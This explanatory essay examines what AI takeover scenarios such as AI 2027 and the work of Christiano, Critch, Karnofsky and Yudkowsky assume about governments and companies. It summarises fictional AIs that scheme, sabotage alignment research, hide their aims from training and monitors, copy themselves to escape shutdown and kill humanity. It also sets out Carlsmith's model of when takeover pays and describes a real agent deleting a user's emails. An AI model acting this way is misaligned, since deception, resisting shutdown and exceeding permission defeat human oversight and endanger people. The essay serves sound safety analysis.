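# What AI takeover scenarios assume about human institutions

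## What a takeover scenario has to assume about people

An AI takeover is an event or slow process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over human affairs against the wishes of most people. The AI in these scenarios is usually misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Extinction is one possible outcome. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, expect that an AI that disempowered humanity in pursuit of its own goals would probably kill everyone. It would also be a takeover if everyone survived but no parliament, court or army could overrule the AI systems.

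No AI takeover has happened, so researchers write scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how control could pass from people to machines. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) welcomed the growing number of scenarios for making the danger concrete, but admitted that they had long been confused about how the scenarios relate and what each one assumes. This is probably partly because authors write them for different purposes. An author who wants to warn sceptical readers will try to show that even a careful society could lose control. A forecast such as *AI 2027* has to describe the society that will probably exist. A planner can assume that governments will behave in a certain way and ask what follows. Barnett and Scher do this with four possible responses to advanced AI (a coordinated global halt, a US national project, light regulation of private companies,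 and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI work), which they use to sort about 400 research questions.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, complains that many of the famous takeover stories look like attempts to persuade readers who doubt that AI could beat competent humans. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything.) The defenders in those stories are therefore at least tolerably competent, and the AI has to be brilliant to get past them. Stories written to persuade sceptics are poor evidence of how competent real defenders would be.

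### The two halves of the story

Any takeover scenario makes assumptions about both the AI and people. The assumptions about the AI cover what it can do and the aims that steer its plans. The assumptions about people include whether a developer releases the system, a regulator inspects it, a rival copies it, or anyone switches it off. Most of these actors are institutions, meaning organised bodies that can act on AI, such as developers, ministries, regulators, courts and armies.

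The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given the halves names. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, calls the technical facts the "problem profile". It includes, for example, which training methods tend to produce AI that schemes against its developers, and how much performance a company gives up by keeping an AI's reasoning readable. People can be uncertain about these facts but cannot choose them. The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles on which civilisation would avoid losing control, and that range is much more up to us. The overall risk combines the two:

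P(failure) = sum over all problem profiles of P(profile) × P(failure, given that profile)

Some invented numbers show how much the second factor can matter. Suppose an easy and a hard problem profile are equally likely. A society that fails on the easy one 5% of the time and on the hard one 60% of the time faces a total risk of 32.5%. With the same technology, a better organised society with failure rates of 1% and 30% faces a total risk of 15.5%.

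Within a scenario, assumptions about the AI's capabilities trade off against assumptions about people's competence. A modestly capable AI can win only if people blunder badly, so a scenario with competent people needs an AI that is very strong or very fast. If events unfold over years, the scenario also has to explain why nobody stopped them.

### Hostile, confused and competent institutions

A competent institution notices a danger, understands it well enough, and acts effectively in time. A confused institution wants to avoid disaster but overlooks, misunderstands or mishandles the danger. A hostile institution has leaders who knowingly pursue aims that harm the public, such as using AI to seize power or helping an AI to do so.

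The three words describe both intent and ability, so they can't be ranked on a single line from bad to good. A ministry that plans a coup with the help of AI may be well run, which makes matters worse, or its leaders may be muddled as well as malicious and lose control of the system they meant to use. Kendiukhov imagines a political appointee who telephones a laboratory and orders it to switch off its safety filtering because the filtering hurts industrial competitiveness. The order looks hostile from inside the laboratory, but the appointee may be confused and sincerely believe the filtering is useless. In that case better evidence might change the order, though it would not help against an appointee who wanted the harm.

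Competence consists of several abilities, and an institution can have some without the others. Kendiukhov has collected real mishaps at AI companies that illustrate failures of most of these abilities.

- **Noticing.** A coding error at OpenAI flipped the sign of the reward signal in a training run, so that the model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that human raters had marked down. The team was asleep and found out only after the run had finished.
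- **Understanding.** An internal AI agent at Meta posted an answer without approval. A colleague took its inaccurate advice for sound and acted on it, and for a time employees could see sensitive data that they had no authority to view.
- **Deciding.** Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has said that after a major security incident he wrote a memo calling the company's protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". By his account the personnel department told him his concerns were "racist" and "unconstructive", and the company later fired him.
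- **Acting together.** This is a failure of several institutions at once. Carlsmith describes the pattern: one developer is cautious, another is not, each worries that the other will gain power or market share, and so each has a reason to take greater risks.
- **Acting in time.** The director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs connected an AI agent to her real email. It began to delete messages, she could not make it stop, and she ended up running to her computer to halt it by hand.

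None of these incidents came near catastrophe, and Kendiukhov chose them to make a case, so we can't infer from them how often companies get things right. The Aschenbrenner story also rests on one man's account. But the incidents do show that the abilities can fail separately, since the alignment director noticed the danger, understood it and decided at once, but still acted late.

Carlsmith divides competence differently, into three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to build more capable AI safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back when a step would be unsafe. He compares the task to exploring a dark cave whose walls carry toxic slime. Safety progress is the lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is the torch that finds it, and capability restraint is the discipline to stand still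 until the slime has melted. The comparison makes it clearer that an institution with no technical remedy can still be competent, provided that it knows it has none and waits.

### Why human defences change what the AI does

How people would respond to an AI's actions also affects what the AI chooses to do in the first place. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith asks what would have to be true for an AI to rationally attempt takeover. He revised his list of conditions in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025).

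Some of the prerequisites concern agency. The AI must be able to search over plans, choose between them and carry them out, and this planning must drive its behaviour in the case at hand. It must stick to a plan once it has one, and the plans it considers must include ones for seizing power. Other prerequisites concern motivation. The AI must care about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough to win power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task would gain little from a month-long campaign. Carlsmith expects ordinary commercial development to produce systems that meet these conditions, or nearly meet them, because companies want systems that can carry out a week-long project or run a business.

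The remaining prerequisite is that the AI's incentives, taken together, favour the attempt. Here Carlsmith thinks the case is much less clear. He assumes that a rational AI makes the attempt only if it sees a realistic chance of success, and he names five things it would weigh:

- *p*, its estimate of the chance of success
- *A*, its ambition, or how much it values the world it would control afterwards
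- *I*, its inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing
- *F*, its aversion to trying and failing
- *S*, its satisfaction with the best option that does not involve takeover

Carlsmith treats the decision as a rough expected-value calculation. One simple way to write it is that the AI attempts takeover if

*p* × (*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*) × *F* > *S*

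His own illustration is an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system for about $10 million. She rates her chances at 50-50, and if she succeeds she will have to live on the run. Suppose, with invented scores, that she gives 10 to having the money in those circumstances, 3 to her dislike of lying and stealing, 6 to her fear of failure and 2 to her present job. At even odds the theft scores 0.5 × (10 − 3) − 0.5 × 6 = 0.5, which is less than 2, so she keeps her job. At a 90% chance of success it scores 5.7, so she steals. The theft outscores her job once her chance of success is above about 62%.

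Her moral character stays the same throughout, but the quality of the payment system's security and of the police changed her decision. Monitoring, computer security and a practised shutdown procedure could similarly turn an AI away from takeover without changing its aims. Carlsmith calls this "option control" and distinguishes it from "motivation control", which shapes the aims themselves. Societies use both to deal with crime, by making theft difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

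Institutions can also make a takeover more likely by handing power to AI. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, points out that an AI can sabotage a laboratory's computer security more easily if AI already does most of the security work, and can coerce people more easily if it runs the police and the army. Strong defences at a laboratory do little good if the company has already put the AI in charge of them. Carlsmith places loss-of-control scenarios on a spectrum according to how much power people gave away and how much the AI took.

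Deterrence has limits. Carlsmith assumes that the AI judges its chances fairly well, but an overconfident system might attack against terrible odds, and a patient one might behave until the odds improved. The bigger limit is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. If an AI could take over easily and by many routes, *p* would be close to 1 and fear of failure would no longer deter it. Its inhibitions would mostly stop mattering too, since it could look for a route that did not violate them. Its choice would then depend on whether it valued control even slightly more than the alternative. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would hold such an advantage if AI improved very quickly. He does not think it obvious, because weaker AI systems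 would by then have strengthened the world's defences and rival projects would be close behind. But he points out that these protections depend on powerful AI systems that might join the attack, or pursue their own aims, when people need them.

### Warnings, time and forecasts

Institutions respond to what they see, and they need time to respond. A warning shot is a visible AI failure, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to act. It prompts nothing if nobody notices it or if a company explains it away, so a scenario with many warning shots has to include some account of how people interpret them.

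Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which determines how long people have to react. People who argue for a "fast" or "slow" takeoff often mean different things by the term, so *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects the rival definitions. Much current safety work consists of testing a system, finding a fault and fixing it, but CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, warns in its online textbook that a fast takeoff might leave only one chance to get things right.

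Lead time is the months or years that a developer or country can spend on safety before a rival catches up. Unlike takeoff speed, it is something institutions can increase, by agreement or by force. How much they increase it depends on political will, meaning how much cost and delay decision-makers will accept to lower the risk. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks strategies by political will, and the AI could be the same in all of them. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, and the US government acting alone might secure one to three. A leading company with no such help has only its own head start of two to nine months. The lowest-ranked case is a small team inside a company that mostly does not care about the risk.

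A statement such as "AI will take over by 2035" can therefore mean two things. It may be a conditional forecast, which describes what happens if people respond in some stated way, such as carrying on as usual. Or it may be an all-things-considered forecast, which includes the response that people will probably make. In the case of climate change, the philosopher Toby Ord observes that people's efforts have brought emissions below the business-as-usual path and so reduced the risk of extreme warming. This did not refute the old business-as-usual projections, since they described a world in which nobody made the effort. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives an all-things-considered forecast, assigning a probability to a six-premise argument that takes people's likely conduct into account.

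Someone who reads a conditional forecast as a prediction will overrate the danger if people are in fact going to act. But counting on people to act can also be a mistake, because anyone who does so may leave the response to others, and then it may not come.

Researchers make very different assumptions about people, and four views recur. One is that institutions matter little once AI is far more capable than people, because they could not realistically stop it. Another is that careless institutions make even modestly capable AI dangerous. More hopeful writers expect people to act once they see a danger, as they usually have. Others worry most about people or institutions that would cause a takeover themselves or assist one.

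## What companies and governments do in the best-known scenarios

Takeover scenarios differ a good deal in what they require people to do. In some, one committee could prevent the disaster by voting the other way. In others, thousands of managers and officials make small choices that look sensible, and no single choice matters much. To tell these apart, a reader can suppose that the people who made the decision that contributed most to the catastrophe had decided the opposite, while the technology and everyone else stay as described. If that would prevent the catastrophe, the scenario depends on an assumption about those particular people. If the catastrophe would still follow, the cause lies in the technology, or in incentives that would push other people to the same result.

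Of the six scenarios below, only *AI 2027* includes both branches. The verdicts on the other five are inferences from their plots.

### The early decisions in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain trains a series of AI agents mainly to speed up its own AI research, and each agent helps to build the next. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his colleagues wrote the scenario by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. They scrapped and rewrote it many times until they found it plausible.

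In AI 2027, several decisions narrow people's options long before anyone suspects that an AI is misaligned. In January 2027 OpenBrain chooses not to release its new model, Agent-2. Only about 200 of its staff, 50 US officials and Chinese spies know what the model can do. In February a memo offers the President choices that range from business as usual to nationalising the company. His advisers, leaders of the tech industry, tell him that nationalisation would destroy what makes the company valuable. He therefore only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's military contract, and China steals Agent-2 soon afterwards.

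In May new security-clearance rules take effect, and some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their positions because their superiors fear they might leak. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only external releases as deployment, so it shows the institute nothing. In July the trailing American companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the President already sides with OpenBrain. In August China approaches American diplomats about a possible arms control treaty, without success.

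None of these people want a disaster. The officials know that AI is advancing very fast, but they worry more about how close behind China is. The President asks whether the AI systems are really on America's side. OpenBrain assures him that they are fully obedient, and he has no independent way to check. Officials also agree with the company on an emergency shutdown system for datacentres, though they think a rogue AI is unlikely. They act mostly out of confusion, though commercial self-interest also has some influence on the advice that reaches the President.

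### Discovery, leak and vote

By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. Agent-4's training rewarded success at difficult tasks but could check for honesty in only a narrow range of cases, so the system never properly adopted the written principles the company gave it. Its job includes designing the next system, Agent-5, and it plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead of the humans.

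The first evidence against Agent-4 comes from Agent-3, an older model that helps to monitor it. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some alignment tasks, meaning research into making AI follow its intended aims. Noise would normally make results worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting concepts of deception and AI takeover that its tasks don't call for. The safety team circulates a memo proposing to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and build a more transparent model, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but all the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

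This part of the story is fairly optimistic about the people in it, who catch the AI scheming. Kokotajlo and his co-authors acknowledge in a note that they find it very plausible that nobody would catch it, in which case there would be no vote.

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House worries about misalignment, job losses and the power of a private company. It expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of government representatives and company leaders. It also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest. The leak does not stop Agent-4, but the committee now has to decide what to do about it while the public is watching and angry.

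Worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project now depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets extra safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

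The story then splits into two endings. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the "race" ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the "slowdown" ending. It has the same evidence in both, but in the slowdown ending public pressure and the members' own fear lead two of the ten to vote the other way.

### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little and edits its written principles. This removes the warning signs but not their cause. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, and in November the company starts using Agent-5 internally.

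A second chance to pause comes the same month. DeepCent has slipped to three months behind OpenBrain, and China's leader fears that American AI could topple his government. His own safety researchers have also frightened him by arguing that AI is misaligned. He offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause, and most of the American public favours talks. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President that America shouldn't stop while it is winning, and he agrees.

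*AI 2027* treats December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. Until then, they could still have shut the AIs down. The race ending therefore requires first the committee and then the President to fail, even though each has a workable alternative. From 2028, Agent-5 advises politicians and spreads through the economy and the armed forces. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty for their governments and use it to install a common successor that serves the AIs themselves. In mid-2030, that system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

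### The slowdown ending, and whether one vote is enough

In the other branch, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, so they have to send each other messages in English. The company brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which quintuples its expertise. The researchers question isolated copies about their past work, and the copies contradict one another because they can't agree on a story. These contradictions prove the deception, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

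Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in readable English, so people can see any plotting. It is also much weaker, speeding up AI research 20-fold compared with Agent-4's 70-fold, and the slowdown soon loses OpenBrain its lead. The President responds by using emergency industrial powers to close the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing capacity to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. Researchers then develop Safer-2, which is aligned. China's leaders choose a quick alignment method that does not work, but their misaligned AI accepts a deal with the stronger American one, and humanity survives.

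In *AI 2027*, reversing the vote averts the catastrophe, but several other things also have to go right. The company bosses have to give up their projects without a legal fight, and the new alignment method has to work. When a superintelligent successor arrives in April 2028, some of the safety team beg for more time. OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind, the same argument that wins in the race ending. The decision turns out well in this ending only because the earlier technical work happened to succeed. A very small group ends up in charge of the AIs, which is why Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the team's later work, describe the scenario's alternative to extinction as an irreversible concentration of power.

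In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the hopeful ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". He wrote the piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but in his own name.

Harms's strongest objection is that Agent-4 would not stay in its datacentre. In the scenario it stays because an escape might be noticed and OpenBrain already trusts it with more and more. Harms points out that Agent-4 will have read *AI 2027* online, and so will know that a committee may shut it down. He expects it to copy itself elsewhere in advance, prepare retaliation against a shutdown, and find governments willing to host it in return for its help, such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia. If he is right, a vote in October comes too late, and reversing it would not prevent the catastrophe.

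In a note, AI 2027 lists reasons why a misaligned AI might escape, including that it might have trouble aligning its successor and that the penalty for being caught might be mild in the middle of a race. The scenario treats escape as possible but not the most likely course. Whether the committee's vote matters therefore depends partly on a guess about how an AI would weigh risks, and nobody can yet test that guess on a system like Agent-4.

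Harms also doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously, since leaders who are used to managing humans will assume that better oversight is enough. He expects that if one country rolled back its models, the other would overtake it, and that if both paused, enthusiasts would carry the models to a third country. A global moratorium seems to him the only option likely to work, but he thinks it would be extremely hard to get.

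The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, has since changed some of these assumptions in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which gives OpenBrain two American rivals only one month behind and alters the step at which OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4. A reader on the forum LessWrong said the new scenario's two main assumptions are that Agent-4 resists and that the US government acts competently.

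### How competent is the government in *AI 2027*?

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* counts *AI 2027* among the stories in which people are fairly capable. A commenter on the paper objected that Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, does not regard its US government as competent. Kokotajlo has written that the scenario "depicts an incompetent government being puppeted/captured by corporate lobbyists" and does not show what a competent government would do.

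The US government in AI 2027 is competent against espionage but confused about misalignment. On the most important decisions, the President takes advice from tech industry leaders about nationalising an AI company, relies on OpenBrain's word that its AI is obedient, and turns down a treaty after a single question from OpenBrain's leaders. Against spies, the same officials tighten security after the theft of Agent-2, wiretap OpenBrain's employees and catch the last Chinese agent. They also draw up plans for several emergencies.

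Harms thinks the same government is saner than the real one would be. He predicts worse information security and less concern for safety, and he "actively disbelieve[s]" that AI would be the administration's second priority by February 2027. He thinks a President who calmly defers to his advisers is too predictable to be Trump. He also expects many alarms, all ambiguous enough that powerful people learn to ignore them.

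Vice President JD Vance, who might have to decide whether to pause AI development, told the columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that he had read AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he did not know, because China might not pause as well. OpenBrain's executives make the same argument to the Oversight Committee in the scenario, but one hesitant answer in an interview is weak evidence of what Vance would do if he received a safety team's memo.

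Much of the disagreement arises because the fictional government is being compared with different things. Kokotajlo compares it with a good government, Harms with the real one, and the low-competence essay with the far worse conduct that it recommends authors explore, so all three can be right. The criticism that the people are too capable is strongest against the slowdown ending, where a government that could not check a company's safety claims in August reorganises an industry in November. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues instead that the scenario understates people's means of defence.

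### Two stories about one company

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), by Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, tells a similar story, but no vote takes place. A company called OpenEye develops a model, U3, through a loop in which AI improves AI. U3 automates most of the company's research. Its reasoning becomes unreadable, and staff worry about its aims. The company's leaders know about both problems but continue because commercial and foreign rivals are close. U3 appears to behave well while it takes over the company's computers. It later provokes a war between the United States and China, releases engineered pathogens, and leaves only a small number of people alive under its control.

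The most important decision OpenEye's leaders make is to keep using U3, a system they can no longer read. They are confused about how dangerous it is and believe they have no time to find out. If they had stopped, U3 would not have taken over, but the rivals that made them hurry would still have had the same methods and the same reasons to continue. Stopping would have removed one AI and given OpenEye some months. It would have averted the catastrophe only if OpenEye had used that time to find a safer method that others adopted, or to persuade a government to restrain the other developers.

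In the middle chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, the fictional company has even less evidence to act on. The developer, Galvanic, sets its new AI, Sable, to work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Sable runs overnight on about 200,000 chips, and much of its reasoning is in a form that people cannot read. During the run it works out that it wants things its makers do not, and it finds a way to protect those aims from later training. Galvanic then sells access to Sable. Copies escape, acquire money and recruit human helpers. Sable designs a disease that makes a shrinking population depend on AI for treatment and labour, until the AI no longer needs people.

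Galvanic's managers go ahead even though they know in general terms, as their competitors do, that nobody can verify the aims of such a system. They have no specific warning, such as a leaked memo or a suspicious test result. Better monitoring might have helped, but Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story to show an AI getting past ordinary precautions. They expect that building a superintelligence with anything like present methods would lead to the same end point, though they do not claim that events would unfold in this way.

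If Galvanic had cancelled the run, another company would have done a similar one later, so no single company could have prevented the catastrophe by deciding differently. Developers would have prevented it if they had all stopped, which is why the book argues for an international halt. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore assume that governments will let the companies continue.

### Stories with no decisive moment

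In Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), AI products lie or break rules in ways that customers notice, and each time developers train the bad behaviour away. When the complaints stop, people too readily conclude that they know how to handle such problems. But punishing an AI whenever someone catches it lying can teach it either to be honest or to lie only when nobody will notice, and the test results look the same in both cases. Meanwhile businesses hand over more and more work to AI systems, until the systems together are capable of defeating humanity.

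The developers in Karnofsky's story are understandably confused, because every fix appears to work. He presents the story as what he expects to happen if people pay little attention to the problem. Avoiding that outcome would require developers to change a habit they share. They would have to treat each lie they catch as a sign that they had missed others, and hold back until they could tell whether an AI was being honest or hiding something.

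In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky describes how the world might avoid catastrophe without great competence, and he calls danger likely by default but not assured. Much depends on how accurately human judges reward the behaviour they want. AI companies have ordinary commercial reasons to improve that accuracy, since customers do not want a product that deceives them. If the leading developers made this improvement together, they might well avert the catastrophe, but one cautious company among careless ones would make less difference.

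*What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, rejects the picture of a malicious AI that suddenly overpowers the world. In the first half of his scenario, institutions use machine learning to pursue whatever they can measure, because it is good at improving measured results. A police force trying to reduce complaints and make citizens report that they feel safe ends up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. Companies raise their profits by manipulating customers. For a time people notice these problems and choose better measures, but the economy becomes too complicated for them to follow, and there may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

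The second half of Christiano's scenario adds AI systems that have learned to seek influence. They behave well as long as doing so gains them more influence. Eventually society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed at once. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a chain of failures. Christiano also says that people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them, and so may never find the will for an expensive response.

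No single decision in the story determines the outcome. Firms, investors and ministries each delegate a little more, knowing that AI does the job better on the measures they use. If one of them refuses, its competitors carry on. Reversing course late would not help much either. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees. Once they do most of the work, people have no other way to get it done, the system could stop anyone who tried to remove it, and almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose the attempt. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says he could cut almost any single factor from his account and some risk would remain. Only early restraint by many institutions at once would prevent the catastrophe.

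Andrew Critch designed his scenario to be hard to reverse. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), companies buy software that recommends management decisions, and then let it manage. Automated firms outcompete the rest, trade more and more with one another, and form what Critch calls a production web, which can run without people. Company boards are worried and overwhelmed. Courts can find no harm to act on, because competition law is based on consumer welfare and consumer goods have never been cheaper. By the time everyone agrees that the companies no longer serve humanity, their facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies then use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

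The boards know roughly what is happening, but they fail to act together and later fail to act in time. A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that tends to continue whichever people or firms take part, so a chief executive who refuses to automate loses the market to one who agrees. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea and comments on it as tkgilbert, recommends studying market structure, such as whether monopolies or unions exist and whether industry has captured its regulator, rather than the choices of particular firms.

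A good objection to this story is that if each company's AI did what its owners wanted, they would not let it use up the air they breathe. The story therefore seems to require either AI systems that do not serve their owners or owners who cannot agree to stop, even when their lives depend on it. The second is a strong assumption, though it would be easier to believe if people took a long time to notice the harm. Later writing on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence to AI, addresses the same question.

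### The verdicts compared

| Scenario | Decision the catastrophe needs | Kind of failure | Does it survive reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | A company–government committee keeps using Agent-4 despite a memo on its misalignment; the President then refuses a pause treaty | Confusion under time pressure, with some self-interest | No, according to the authors; yes, if Agent-4 escapes first |
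| Clymer | Company leaders keep using U3 though they cannot read its reasoning | Confusion and lack of time | Probably, but later and through a rival's AI |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | One developer trains and sells Sable; governments allow it | Confusion, with no specific warning | Yes, unless all developers stop |
| Karnofsky | Developers take each fix for a cure | Confusion | Perhaps not, if the leading developers change together |
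| *What failure looks like* | Many institutions delegate to AI that pursues measurable targets | Confusion, then lack of time | Yes |
| Critch | Firms automate management and governments leave the market rules alone | Failure to act together, then lack of time | Yes, unless the rules change |

*AI 2027* is the only scenario in which reversing a single vote clearly saves people, and it works because a powerful government supports the decision. The President shuts down OpenBrain's American rivals and gives OpenBrain enough computing capacity to stay ahead of China. In other scenarios, OpenEye and Galvanic would have to stop without such help. Across the six stories, good judgement at the leading company matters less than whether anyone can restrain its rivals.

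None of the six catastrophes requires a hostile institution. A few people show traces of hostility, such as a chief executive who feigns neutrality and, in the slowdown ending, committee members who daydream about ruling the world, but each disaster could still happen without them. This may reflect the writers' interests more than the world, since all of them work on AI safety and worry mainly about what AI does when nobody intends harm.

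### What a story can show about probability

A detailed scenario can show that some series of steps could lead to catastrophe. It also makes weak steps easier to spot than a general argument does, as when readers asked why Agent-4 would do nothing. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as told. If ten steps each have an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%. The catastrophe itself can still be far more likely than the story, because it could happen in other ways too.

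Harms also argues that *AI 2027* leaves out delays that are likely in practice. The scenario aims at predictive accuracy but depicts only one of many possible futures. Its authors chose the most plausible next step each time, so very little in the scenario delays anyone's plans. Wars, tariffs and scandals will interrupt the real course of events, and they can slow it down more than lucky breaks can speed it up. Harms says the single most likely date for loss of control in the authors' model is the end of 2027, but the median is around 2030 or 2031. He predicted that people would look back on the scenario and call it too fast.

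The two endings can mislead in a similar way, because each follows from a 6–4 vote and readers may take them to be equally likely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people have a 50% chance of detecting the misalignment, a 50% chance of voting to slow down if they detect it, and a 40% chance of success if they slow down. They would then avoid a takeover by this route 10% of the time. If the committee were certain to vote for caution, that would rise to 20%. The risk would still be 80%, even though the vote decides the outcome in the story, because detection and repair can also fail.

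The reversal test has the same limit. Critch's catastrophe survives the test because he wrote a story about a process that no single actor can stop, which doesn't tell us whether real markets are that hard to stop. An author can also assume that institutions respond well. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, simply assumes that the government does what the team recommends.

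Repeated trials would be more informative than another single story because they would show how often people in the committee's position vote to stop. Harms notes that Kokotajlo had run many tabletop simulations of the race to superintelligence before writing *AI 2027*, with people playing the companies and governments, and asks Kokotajlo to compile statistics on how they ended. Those statistics would still depend on who the players were and what the organisers told them about the AI.

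## The view that institutions matter little once AI is far more capable

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable, people have almost no chance to save themselves after the overnight training run. The two men and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger think real life would be much the same. They think an AI far more capable than people would defeat a well-run government about as surely as a badly run one. Institutions could still prevent a takeover, but only by making sure nobody builds such an AI.

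### Why the contest would be hopeless

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), written mostly by Bensinger, sets out the reasoning for this view. He sees no reason for AI to stop improving at human level. Go programs, for example, went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. He pictures a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed and get through about two hundred years of research every week.

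Bensinger admits that experiments would slow the AI down, just as a car that is 100 times faster does not make a shopping trip 100 times faster. But he expects the AI to plan as carefully as the engineers of a space probe, who can run only a few tests. It could also work with tiny machines or engineered microorganisms, which allow quick experiments.

All this ability would be harmless if the AI wanted what people want. MIRI expects it not to, because training rewards a system's behaviour without revealing the aims behind it. Almost any long-term aim gives an AI a reason to stop people from switching it off, and to behave well until it is strong enough to win. Tests can't settle whether an AI wants what people want, because an AI with no chance of taking over is in a different situation from one with a real chance, and people might see the second situation only once.

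MIRI compares a conflict between humanity and a far more capable AI to a war between a 21st-century army and an 11th-century one. A medieval kingdom with honest ministers and excellent spies would lose that war about as quickly as a corrupt one. In Carlsmith's calculation, the AI's chance of success would be close to 1 whoever was defending, so better defenders would hardly deter it.

### Weak claims about society

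In *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, Bensinger (2023) argues that the case for AGI ruin needs strong assumptions only about alignment and what he calls the deployment problem. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) The deployment problem is what to do once somebody has AGI, since the technology will spread and somebody may use a dangerous version.

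Bensinger says the argument needs only weak claims about society. His example is that if fifty random large AI companies were able to use dangerous AGI, at least one would. This assumption looks modest because it doesn't require the typical company to be reckless. If each company independently had, say, a 5% chance of using the system, the chance that at least one would use it would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

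With five companies instead of fifty, however, the chance falls to about 23%. A government or treaty that limited the technology to a few developers would therefore lower the chance considerably, but that depends on whether institutions can impose such a limit.

Companies also influence one another. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a plan in which one leading developer stops research into more capable AI, moves those staff to alignment and products, and resumes if no rival follows. If such a pause persuaded others to follow, the chance that everyone held back would be higher than a calculation that treats their decisions as independent suggests.

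Bensinger's other weak claim is that humanity does not reliably increase its efforts in proportion to how important, difficult and strange a problem is. Both he and Yudkowsky say they have no elaborate theory of politics. When the researcher Richard Ngo suggested that Yudkowsky must rule out deep cooperation between the United States and China before AI had caused any disasters, Yudkowsky replied that it "sounds like something that has never happened". He said he was sceptical of any political response that went better than any before it.

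Bensinger predicts that a successful response will not happen. Such a response needs many things to go right, so he thinks he can doubt it without knowing which of them will go wrong.

### Would a ban only postpone the problem?

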